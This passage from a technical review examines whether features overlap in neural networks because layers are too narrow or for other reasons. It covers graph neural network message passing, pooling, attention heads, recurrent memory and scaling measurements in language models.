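Two further results support the point that width is not the obstacle. The Weisfeiler-Leman test is a procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels, and it marks the limit of what ordinary message passing can distinguish. *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (2024) proves that node vectors with a single channel are enough to match it, given a suitable activation function. Nikolentzos and colleagues also tested width in practice. They changed the input at one leaf of a small tree and trained a four-layer GIN to detect the change from a node four steps away, inside a densely connected part of the graph. For a change of fixed size, accuracy improved as the hidden layers widened to 64 channels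 and then stopped improving. (Width can help when nodes do have unique identifiers. In that case *What graph neural networks cannot learn* derives lower bounds on the depth needed to detect a cycle, and the bounds fall as width rises.)

### How many dimensions the nodes use

When each node's input is a single positive number, every node's vector after the first layer of a GCN without biases is a multiple of the same vector, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. This remains true after the second and third layers, so sixteen channels hold sixteen scaled copies of one number. Biases break this pattern, though perhaps only slightly. When Nikolentzos and colleagues trained GINs with biases on graphs of film collaborations, using degree as the input, the distances between node vectors still correlated almost perfectly with the differences in weighted walk counts.

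High cosines are much less surprising if the node vectors use only a few dimensions. Four random directions include a pair with an absolute cosine above 0.9 about 92% of the time in a plane, half the time in three dimensions, and a fifth of the time in four. The observed rates of 88%, 64% and 44% lie in the range expected for random directions in two or three dimensions. Chance alone would not favour triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon over the other four pairs, so the structure of the cycles still matters. But when the network uses so few dimensions, a little structure may be enough to produce the observed rates.

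The low threshold for active probes also makes it unclear whether the aligned features are separate features. Suppose a layer represents only "this node is in a short cycle", with equal scores for triangles and squares and lower scores for pentagons and hexagons. If all four kinds of node are equally common, a triangle node ties with a third of the other nodes and scores higher than the rest. The triangle probe then has an AUC of ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ = 0.83. The square probe has the same AUC, and the two directions coincide. Both probes easily pass the 0.60 threshold, although the layer does not distinguish triangles from squares.

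Superposition requires that each feature can be recovered, and here neither can. The layer has one coarse feature that an observer has given two names. Some of the aligned pairs may also be single features, but the published cosines do not show how many. Pertl and colleagues note that in the rare runs where all four directions nearly coincide, the network seems to have a general measure of "cycleness", which is the same merging on a larger scale. A confusion table for the node-level probes, or a higher threshold, would help distinguish merging from overlap.

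It is also unclear whether 16 channels were enough. The count of four features includes only the motifs the researchers named. Even in the simplified example with one bridge per cycle, three layers can distinguish nine kinds of node, and extra bridges would add more. If the network needs to distinguish many of these, it could have more features than channels.

Pertl and colleagues describe message passing as a source of "capacity pressure", because it packs many neighbours' features into a vector of fixed size. This is the weak form of the claim, which implies that a wider layer would help.

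*gLSTM* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task that isolates the effect of how much a node must store. A central node has N neighbours, each with a different key and a randomly chosen value. It must store all N pairs in the first layer, because the query for one of the keys arrives only in the second. If "key i has value j" counts as a feature, 16 neighbours require 256 possible features, 16 of which are active at once. The paper found that this bottleneck can exhaust the storage capacity of a node's vector, and that an architecture with a matrix of memory at each node does better. Consistent with this, *How Wide and How Deep?* (You, Zheng and Cartlidge, 2025) found that larger hidden dimensions reduced the compression of information during message passing on nine ordinary data sets.

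The main limitation of the cycle experiment is that it used only one width, 16 channels per layer, with a small weight decay of 0.00001. The researchers also did not compare cycles with other kinds of graphs at that width. The experiment shows strong alignment in a layer that is nominally wide enough, but it cannot show whether 64 or 256 channels would reduce the alignment. Arguments about the information available to each node give stronger support for the claim that overlap can persist at any width, though when nodes receive identical information, the result is lost information rather than superposition.

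### Pooling and the channel axes

Switching the cycle networks from mean to max pooling reduced node-level alignment in all three architectures, but only the drop for GCNs, from 87.8% to 78.8%, is clearly larger than chance variation between runs. At graph level, the share of GCN runs with an aligned pair fell by more than half, while the share of GIN runs with one rose from 1.1% to 9.2%.

Pertl and colleagues explain the benefit as follows. Suppose a channel has the value 1 for a triangle and 1 for a hexagon. After max pooling, its value is 1 whether the graph contains one or both, so the channel cannot signal the combination. Mean pooling would give a higher value when both are present. Max pooling therefore encourages the network to represent the two motifs on different channels. This reasoning applies most directly to motifs that share a label. The most frequently aligned pairs did not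 share one, which may be why the reduction was modest.

Pooling also affects whether features line up with single channels, and therefore whether the channels are polysemantic. With mean pooling, rotating every node vector rotates the average in the same way, so no axes are special. Max pooling takes the maximum of each channel separately, which makes the channel axes special, as a ReLU does. The group measured the effect with an alignment index. For each feature, they divided the largest absolute entry in its direction by the direction's length, then averaged these ratios over all features. The ratio is 1 for a feature on one channel and 0.71 for a feature split evenly between two.

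They then varied pooling gradually with a power mean, which for positive values is

(Σ xᵢᵖ / N)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For the values 3, 1, 0 and 0, it gives 1 at p = 1 and 1.58 at p = 2. On the chains with 16 types, alignment generally rose as p increased above 1, with both 10 and 22 channels. This is partly because the gradient is proportional to xᵢᵖ⁻¹. At p = 2, the node with the value 3 receives three times the update of the node with the value 1, so training strengthens entries that are already large. Noise also contributes, because max pooling picks out chance spikes, and a feature concentrated in one large entry is less affected by them than one spread thinly over many.

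Sharper pooling inside the last message-passing layer also reliably lowered the number of node-level features per axis. Sharper pooling over the whole graph did so only in the 22-channel networks. In the networks with 10 channels for 16 types, the shortage of dimensions outweighed the effect of sharper pooling. The type of pooling can thus change how much features share channels, even when width and data stay the same.

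### Low-rank solutions with spare channels

A layer can have enough channels and still leave some of them unused. On the chains, Pertl and colleagues tracked the numerical rank of the pooled vectors, which is the number of dimensions they effectively occupy. They computed it by counting the singular values that were at least a ten-thousandth of the largest. In some runs of a 16-channel network, the rank rose to 16. In others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of active features, while accuracy remained high. When the rank is below the number of active features, the features must overlap, as they do in a layer with too few channels, but here the limit comes from training.

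One cause is the last ReLU. If a channel's input to it is negative for every graph, the ReLU sets the channel to zero everywhere and that dimension disappears. No gradient passes through a ReLU whose input is negative, so the channel has difficulty recovering.

The other cause is a barrier in the loss. The network scores each class separately, and its loss falls when an example gets strongly negative scores for the wrong classes. Three classes in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, with cosines of −0.5. If one of them begins to move into an unused third dimension, so that its component there is 0.6 and its component in the plane shrinks to 0.8, its cosines with the other two rise to −0.4. The wrong classes then get less negative scores, the loss increases, and gradient descent reverses the move. The researchers saw small singular values rise briefly and fall back during training, as this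 account predicts.

The barrier can operate only while there are enough dimensions for such an arrangement. In r dimensions, at most r + 1 directions can all be more than 90 degrees apart, and at most 2r can all be at least 90 degrees apart. Sixteen classes could therefore occupy anywhere from 8 to 15 dimensions with no positive cosine between any two of them.

The amount of overlap this forces varies widely. In 8 dimensions the classes would form eight opposed pairs, with a cosine of −1 within each pair. In 15 dimensions the cosine between any two classes could be −0.07, which would hardly matter to anyone interpreting the network. Pertl and colleagues classify both cases as collapsed, because their definition covers any run whose rank is below the number of active features. It therefore includes every run in which the layer has fewer channels than active features, however well training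 went. This partly explains their finding that collapse is more common in narrower layers.

These solutions differ from over-smoothing, in which node vectors within a graph become more alike as layers are added. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) treats over-smoothing as a special case of rank collapse, in which repeated mixing leaves only a pattern fixed by the graph's connections. That mechanism depends on input structure. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) found that falling effective rank tracks the loss of performance in deep graph networks better than the usual measures of similarity between neighbours. The chain networks had only two message-passing layers and often remained accurate, and the variation between graphs collapsed. Their low rank comes from the activation function and the loss, and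 the same graphs led to full rank in other runs, so it is a side effect of training, like incidental polysemanticity.

A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, substantially reduced the number of dead channels in 15 runs of a GIN. But those networks had 12 types and only 6 channels in the final layer, so some overlap would have remained even at full rank. Whether the change would remove overlap in a layer with more channels than types is untested.

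## Attention across positions

Attention heads in a transformer also add together vectors from different positions. In a graph, fixed edges determine which vectors mix, whereas a head recalculates the proportions for every text. Adding the vectors could crowd the features of many positions into one vector and make it unclear which position each feature came from.

### One attention head, step by step

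Each position in the text holds a token (a word or part of a word) and has its own vector in the residual stream. A head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the usual length of these vectors, dₖ, as the width of the stream divided by the number of heads. With a stream of 1,024 dimensions and 16 heads, dₖ is 64.

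To update position i, the head takes four steps:

1. It computes a score for each position j that it can see, by taking the inner product of i's query with j's key and dividing by √dₖ.
2. It turns the scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
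3. It multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix, which restores the width of the stream, and the model adds the result to the vector at i.

An attention head adds Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to position i, where αᵢⱼ is the weight on position j, xⱼ is the vector there, W_V produces the values, and W_O is the output matrix. The queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and the output matrix (the OV circuit) determine what it copies.

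For given weights, a head maps a feature with direction w in the stream to the direction W_O W_V w, whichever position the feature came from. Mixing positions therefore changes the strength of features but not the angles between their directions, though W_V and W_O can change those angles. If a head carries more than dₖ features at once, its limited width also causes some overlap.

A transformer also avoids the overlap between "is type t" and "is next to type t" that a graph convolutional network's shared matrix forces. It keeps the vector at position i and adds the attention head's output to it, so a feature from another position can have a different direction from a local one.

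### Sixty-four positions in one vector

Suppose each of 64 positions has three active features with the value 1, and a head attends to all the positions evenly. Every weight is 1/64, so the sum contains up to 192 features with the value 1/64, where each position had three at full strength. (If some positions share a feature, there are fewer features and the shared ones are stronger.)

The effect of this crowding depends on the features' directions. If they are random in the head's 64 dimensions, reading one feature at a single position picks up interference from two others, typically √(2/64), or 0.18 times the signal. After the averaging, 191 others interfere, and the typical interference is √(191/64), or 1.7 times the signal. If the directions were orthogonal, the interference would be zero in both cases.

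Features already at the destination also interfere with the imported ones. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions with random directions, three local features at full strength would produce interference about 3.5 times as large as one imported feature. The output matrix can prevent this by amplifying the imported features or giving them separate directions.

Mixing positions makes existing overlap between features more harmful, although it creates no new overlap. Features that are sparse at each position are much less sparse in the average. A feature that is independently active at 1% of positions appears in 47% of averages over 64 positions. The kurtosis also falls, because averaging N independent values divides its excess over 3 by N. If a feature has a kurtosis of 36 at each position, its kurtosis in an average over 64 positions is about 3.5. This is barely above 3, the threshold at which sharing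 dimensions stopped being worthwhile in Scherlis and colleagues' network of squaring neurons. That threshold applies here only loosely, but it suggests that a head trained to take broad averages would represent fewer features rather than pack more into the same space. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one position avoids the problem.

Averaging can also make features cancel. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes models whose only functional attention layer had a pattern fixed by position, so it averaged two tokens regardless of their content. Tokens with the same value reinforced each other, and tokens with opposite values cancelled. The correct belief about the hidden cause took five values, but the belief after attention could only be positive, negative or zero, which gave the direction of the evidence but not its amount.

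### Who bit whom

A plain sum has no order. If the word vectors contain no information about position or role, a head that attends evenly to "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produces the same average for both:

(dog + bites + man) / 3.

Nothing computed from this average can distinguish the sentences, however wide the layers are. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways of combining vectors that preserve such relations. The simplest uses two fixed matrices, A and B, to represent an ordered pair (x, y) as

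r = Ax + By.

With the biter as x and the bitten as y, the first sentence becomes A·dog + B·man and the second becomes A·man + B·dog. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, A·dog and B·dog are nearly orthogonal, so a later layer can read each role separately. Attention layers can do something similar because each head has its own output matrix. One head could attend to the subject and another to the object.

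The drawback is that every noun now has two directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items needs three directions per noun, and representing a tree by applying the matrices repeatedly can require many more.

Two roles are still not enough for a sentence with two events. "The dog bit the man and the cat chased the mouse" has the same nouns in the same roles as "The dog chased the mouse and the cat bit the man". One solution is to represent a pair of nouns with vectors x and y by their outer product xyᵀ, a matrix that contains the product of every entry of x with every entry of y. The table lists what each method requires for 1,000 nouns.

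| Representation | Possible features | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | Which nouns appear |
| Two roles | 2,000 | Who acts and who is acted on |
| Pairs | 1,000,000 | Who acts on whom |

A layer with 1,500 dimensions is therefore wide enough for the plain sum but too narrow to represent the two roles without overlap, which fits the weak form of the claim. With 2,000 dimensions, A and B could map the two roles to separate halves of the space.

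Training may not find such matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a single head's output matrix has low rank, and that nothing guarantees that different heads' matrices are nearly orthogonal. If A and B had a component in common, "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" would overlap at any width. This overlap might even help a later layer detect a dog in either role. But these features are closely related, so their overlap would not explain why neurons respond to unrelated things.

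Networks can also represent relations without multiplying the noun features. The model can add a pointer, which is a code for the position of "man", to the vector at "bites" and leave the features of "man" where they are. It can also give two related positions matching identifiers in a small subspace. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence of both methods in trained transformers. The width a relational task needs therefore depends on the method of binding. If the identifiers are effectively random from one text to the next, they do not correspond to any fixed property of the input, and a probe might miss them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and how common echo features are in real networks is an open question.

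Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, changed the architecture instead, replacing some ordinary attention heads with relational ones. An ordinary head uses the relation between two positions to choose a source but copies only the source's content. A relational head copies a set of comparisons between the two positions and a symbol identifying the source. With the same 768-dimensional stream and 10 million words of training text, the models with relational heads beat standard transformers on a test of grammar, with some of the largest gains on subject–verb agreement. Increasing the share of relational heads brought no further improvement. The form in which a head delivers relational information therefore affects performance at a fixed width, but the experiment did not measure overlap between features.

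### Heads with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 with three apparently unrelated functions. It connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". It connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". It also attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model track line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three functions form separate clusters. An example from 2023 is a head in a four-layer transformer that attended to the preceding token in some places, and in others continued a repeated sequence or matched indentation in code.

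Such a head need not involve superposition, because it can write along many directions. It could use one for years and another for line breaks, and later layers could tell them apart from this head's output alone. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, the rest of the network needs other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the head they describe works this way.

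The opposite mistake is to take a head for polysemantic when it has one general function. Another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it also responds in other contexts, such as labelling the sentiment of a text and following a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its general function is to find content that the model has marked as relevant. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. If that guess is right, a wider key space would not separate them, because the head's task requires it to treat them as instances of a single feature.

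Some small transformers keep independent information well separated. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports an experiment on data generated by five independent hidden factors. Before training, the random starting weights produced substantial overlap between the factors' subspaces. After training, each factor had an approximately two-dimensional subspace nearly orthogonal to the others.

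Heads can still be shared when the factors are separate, according to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026), which examines transformers trained on data of the same kind. The reason is that the task constrains only the heads' combined output. Suppose factor 1 must combine two earlier positions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and factor 2 must combine them with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Two arrangements of two heads produce the same result:

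| Arrangement | Head A attends to the positions with weights | Head B attends to the positions with weights | Factor 1 uses | Factor 2 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | A only | B only |
| Shared | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.8 of A, 0.2 of B | 0.4 of A, 0.6 of B |

A softmax can only approach weights of exactly 1 and 0. In the second arrangement, both heads contribute to the output for both factors, but each factor's output stays in its own subspace, so the factors do not interfere. Like the two neurons whose directions were rotated by 45 degrees, the heads look polysemantic even though the features do not overlap.

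Whether heads specialized in the trained models depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the data-generating process, which describes how that process evolves over time. The data can therefore influence whether factors share heads even when the residual stream has room to keep them apart. Among studies of attention, this result comes closest to the strong form of the claim, although the factors share heads rather than directions.

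### Superposition across heads

Researchers have proposed that a layer may have more attention functions than heads, just as it may have more features than neurons. Under this hypothesis, called attention superposition, one head takes part in several functions and one function is spread over several heads.

Anthropic's first toy model of attention superposition turned out to be ambiguous. It learned skip-trigrams, such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". All the patterns started with the same token, so a single head could not implement several of them. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that two heads can implement a large number of them exactly. The first always predicts the completion that goes with the current token, and the second cancels that prediction unless the starting token is present. Anthropic was then no longer certain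 that the model showed attention superposition, because the heads could be implementing this single algorithm rather than many separate functions.

A later model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), had five known functions but only two heads, which learned to combine them. The arrangement of the functions closely resembled arrangements in Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder, but it tended to appear only when the OV circuits were sparse. Because the model had fewer heads than functions, it cannot show whether functions would still share heads if there were enough heads.

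*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) does test that. The models were trained to solve N regression tasks at once from examples in the input. With at least 2N heads, each task got its own pair of heads, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect. With more than two heads but fewer than 2N, tasks shared heads. In a model with two tasks and three heads, all three heads contributed to both tasks, and one had a negative effect on the first task and a positive effect on the second. Sharing here depended on a shortage of heads, as the weak form predicts.

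Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each of its 100,000 features could move information using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

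Other methods also find functions that cross the boundaries between heads:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at a time. About a quarter of the learned units were spread across several of the original heads.
- Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components that together reproduce its behaviour. The components in attention layers typically spanned several heads.
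- *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces a latent for "in a question starting with 'Which'" to three heads, each of which accounted for more than 10% of its variation.

These results show that functions are spread across heads, but they do not show that there are too few heads. In the example with two factors, both functions were spread over both heads, although each could have had its own head. The number of functions is also uncertain. He and colleagues chose about 6,000 units per layer for a model with 12 heads per layer, and restricted each unit to writing along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that such methods split a function that naturally writes along many directions, such as copying, into many units. They suspect that attention superposition occurs in large language models but know of no confirmed example.

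*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides tentative evidence that attention heads cooperate. In a small transformer, average attention to the correct token levelled off at about 0.8 instead of reaching 1. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the whole model perform worse, which suggests that the heads had adapted to one another's imperfect patterns.

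### Relations and the width of keys

The QK circuit needs overlap because its scores are inner products. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a country to places that do not belong to it. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign, the country's token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. After subtracting averages, the cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with about 0 for other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17, so the head had reversed the sign of their similarity. More width would not remove this overlap, because it is how the head stores the relation. Unwanted overlap occurs when storing one relation also changes the scores for pairs of items that the relation does not concern.

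Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, calculates how wide an attention layer must be to distinguish related pairs of items from unrelated ones. The m items, such as words, are linked by r relations, represented as edges of a directed graph. Given any selection of the items, the layer must give a high score to every pair joined by an edge and a low score to every other pair. Adler measures width by the total key dimension D, which is the number of heads times the key dimension of each head, dₖ.

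A counting argument like Adler and Shavit's for computing features gives the lower limit. Choosing r edges from about m² possible pairs takes on the order of r·log(m²/r) bits. If the stream has width d, the query and key matrices have 2dD parameters between them, so D must be at least on the order of

(r/d) · log(m²/r).

Doubling the width of the stream therefore halves the key dimension needed, D. With 10,000 items and a stream of 1,000 dimensions, and ignoring constant factors, D is about 130 if every item has one relation and about 1,000 if every item has ten. The larger figure is the usual total key dimension for a layer of that width. The items are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the added relations.

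If the stream is wide enough for every item to have its own dimension, and each item has one target, a single small head can match every item to its target. Adler's construction gives every item a random key made of +1s and −1s, and sets each item's query equal to the key of its target. In a head with dₖ dimensions, the correct score is then dₖ, while wrong scores are typically around √dₖ in size. For 1,000 items, a head with 128 dimensions very probably separates every correct pair from the wrong ones. The keys overlap slightly, with a typical cosine of 0.09, because the head is a bottleneck that fits 1,000 keys into 128 dimensions.

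Having several heads helps when the stream is too narrow for the items. The items' vectors then overlap, so a head that stores many relations adds a little of each to every score, and this noise grows with the number of relations stored. Splitting the same total key dimension over several heads leaves fewer relations in each. Adler's main model uses the highest score from any head, so the noise from different heads does not add up. If the scores were summed, several heads would be equivalent to one large head. In experiments, the best number of heads grew in proportion to m/d, the number of items per stream dimension. Several heads still helped with an ordinary softmax and in a complete transformer layer that used word vectors from GPT-2.

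These results support the weak form. More relations require more key dimensions, and a wider stream reduces both the key dimension needed and the benefit of splitting it. The results show limits on what a layer can store reliably, but they do not imply that training would leave overlap when there is room to remove it.

### Features held over time

A recurrent neural network reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a single state vector as its memory, so that vector has to combine information from different positions. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained such networks to reproduce their inputs after a delay. If each input has d features and the delay is τ steps, the state must hold every feature from the current step and the previous τ steps, or d(τ + 1) items. With ten features and a delay of seven steps,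 that is 80 items.

In a network with linear recurrence, each step multiplies the state by a matrix W and adds the new input:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ.

A feature that enters along the direction u points along Wu one step later and W²u after two. The powers of W mark the positions, which resembles Wattenberg and Viégas's method for lists. With one feature and a delay of two steps, a three-dimensional state can hold the values without overlap. W moves each new value from the first dimension to the second and then to the third, and discards it after the output. In a one-dimensional state, W is a single number and values of all three ages lie along the same line, so a linear readout cannot separate them. The three-dimensional arrangement generalizes to any number of features d and any delay τ if the state has d(τ + 1) dimensions. Memory therefore increases the width a network needs, but does not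 force overlap if the network is wide enough.

Sharma and colleagues found that the networks behaved much like linear networks when features were often active, but used an interference-free region of the state space when features were sparse. The angles between features changed abruptly between the two regimes, and the spectral radius of W fell, meaning that memory faded faster. However, Shi and colleagues observe that much of this geometry comes from networks with only two dimensions, so the experiments mostly concern bottlenecks.

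A transformer faces less pressure to compress the whole history into one vector, because it can leave each feature at its original position and have an attention head retrieve it when needed. Brasoveanu and colleagues note that being able to look back at any earlier token removes an inherent reason for this compression.

### Testing attention with room to spare

None of these experiments isolates the effect of mixing positions in a layer with ample width. The toy models of attention superposition have too few heads, and the regression experiment varies the number of heads but not how the task mixes positions. The models with independent factors have room to represent them separately, but the sharing they show is between heads.

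A direct test could use sentences built from a set of 20 nouns, each of which can be the biter or the bitten, giving 40 role-specific features. One group of transformers would have to report who bit whom, and another only which nouns appeared. Both groups would have the same architecture, initial weights and training penalties, and the researcher would test them with the stream and each head set to 40, 80, 160 and 320 dimensions. If the roles only increase the need for width, different nouns should overlap no more in the first group than in the second at any of these widths. The strong form predicts a difference that remains as the layers widen. The researcher would have to measure the overlap between the two directions for the same noun separately, because a network might keep those close together to recognize the noun in either role.

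## Measurements across model and dictionary sizes

Researchers cannot choose the features of a trained language model, but they can compare models of different widths. They have compared loss, sensitivity to the input, the number of neurons in use, and the overlap between output vectors. These are only indirect measures of polysemanticity, because none of them is the number of unrelated features per neuron. Researchers have also widened the sparse autoencoders they use to interpret a model, which does not change the model itself.

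### Overlap and loss in the output layer

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that interference between features helps explain why the loss of language models falls regularly as the models grow. They trained Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder on 10,240 features of unequal frequency, at widths from 8 to 1,024. They varied the weight decay to control how many of the features the model represented.

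With ordinary weight decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones. The loss came from the dropped features, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common they were. Liu and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a term that pushes every feature vector towards length 1. The model now represented all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. This loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width m, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three frequency distributions.

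The exponent follows from the squared cosines behind this error, which average about 1/m when many directions share m dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss. (The loss falls faster if the frequencies are very uneven.)

Weight decay reduced overlap in this experiment, whereas in the earlier example it made "Hong" and "Kong" share a direction. The penalty suppresses whatever varies least, which was the difference between the two words in the earlier example and is the rare features in this one. A model that drops the rare features has fewer directions that can overlap.

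The 1/m law also holds only above a minimum width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were on in an average input. Narrow layers represented some features and gave the rest almost no direction, although the two groups did not differ in the data. As the layers widened, the number of represented features per dimension rose, peaked at about the width where every feature had a direction, and then fell. In theory, this critical width is about E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number that are on. Here that is 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor, compared with the 10,000 needed for orthogonal directions.

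To connect the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They studied the output head, the final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the last activation vector gives that token's score for being the next token. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction, and found that the mean squared cosine between rows roughly followed 1/m. Liu and colleagues did not fit a line because the data were so noisy.

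They fitted the loss as C/m^a plus a constant that could differ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test text. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. A similar calculation from published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

### What an exponent near 1 leaves open

At the widths of existing models, a mean squared cosine of about 1/m does not distinguish the weak form of the claim from the strong one. The table gives the mean squared cosine, in hundred-thousandths, for a hypothetical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in three cases: random directions, the least overlap that geometry permits, and random directions plus a fixed amount of overlap from the data, where every token has a cosine of 0.5 with ten related tokens.

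| Width | Random directions | Least possible | Random plus ten related tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 105 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| 25,000 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The least possible overlap falls to zero at full width, as the weak form predicts, but overlap with related tokens remains, as the strong form predicts. At 1,000 dimensions the three columns differ by only a few per cent, which noisy data would hide. They separate clearly only in layers far wider than the few thousand dimensions of the models that Liu and colleagues studied. An average over more than a billion pairs of tokens is also unlikely to reveal overlap that affects only a few pairs.

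Liu and colleagues argue that training should pull the rows for "cats" and "dogs" together, because both words can follow "I like". In their derivation, this effect adds an amount to the loss that does not depend on width. The fitted constant therefore includes this amount, along with the unavoidable uncertainty of language, and the exponent describes only the part of the overlap that shrinks as width grows.

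The exponent does not establish that interference causes the decline in loss, because wider models also have more layers. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as about m^2.5, rather than the m² expected with a fixed number of layers, so a tenfold increase in width came with roughly three times as many layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss is due to depth, but argue that this part should fall at a similar rate if designers balance depth and width well. They also mention a rival theory in which loss falls as 1/m without any overlap between features, because the noise in many parameters doing the same task averages out. Their theory of the toy model is heuristic, and their analysis covers only tokens in the output head, not the millions of features that a model may represent in earlier layers.

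### Trading depth for width

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so a wider model with the same number of parameters has fewer layers. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes of small transformer at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and looked for a property of the trained model that tracks which shape works best.

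Their measure comes from gradients. For an input x, the table J(x) records how much each output changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. From it they compute

G = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), and F = √(Σ Gᵢⱼ²).

The entry Gᵢⱼ is large when small changes to inputs i and j move the outputs in the same direction. Sun and colleagues call this overlap in responses gradient superposition. In the toy autoencoder without its ReLU, J is WᵀW, so F depends directly on the overlap between feature directions. For two directions of length 1, F is 1.41 when they are orthogonal and 2.26 when the cosine between them is 0.5.

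However, F also grows with the strength of the response. If the two directions are orthogonal, and so don't overlap, but are long enough that each output is 1.3 times its input, F is 2.39. Sun and colleagues rescale the language models' outputs to reduce this effect, but F still combines strength and overlap. F also compares input coordinates, which here stand for the possible bytes at each position in the text, rather than features in a hidden layer. A change in F is therefore not a change in the number of features per dimension.

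At each size from 10 million parameters up, shapes with lower loss had lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. Sun and colleagues explain the association by arguing that a model that fits noise in its training data reacts too strongly to new inputs, which raises both the loss and F. They prove this for linear regression but offer it only as an interpretation of the language model results. A low F can also mean that a network has learned little. In one of their toy autoencoders, F and the loss both fell as the number of training examples increased, but a model that always output the average did slightly better, with an F of zero.

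Their fit of the best model shapes bears more directly on width. In that fit, the best shape for a model with ten times as many parameters had about 2.9 times the depth but only 1.9 times the width. If the number of features a model represents grows faster than its width, models scaled this way will have more features per dimension as they grow. The experiment did not count features, and its largest models were tiny by current standards.

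### Neurons needed per token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons a model needs for each token in 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The method keeps the most strongly activated neurons, sets the others to zero and records how much the loss rises. The reported figure is the smallest share of neurons that keeps the rise within 2.9%. That limit comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which had found strong sparsity in a single model.

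In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. In all four families of dense models, which can use every neuron on every token, the share fell and the number rose as the models grew.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
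|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts cover all layers together, so some of the increase can come from depth rather than width.

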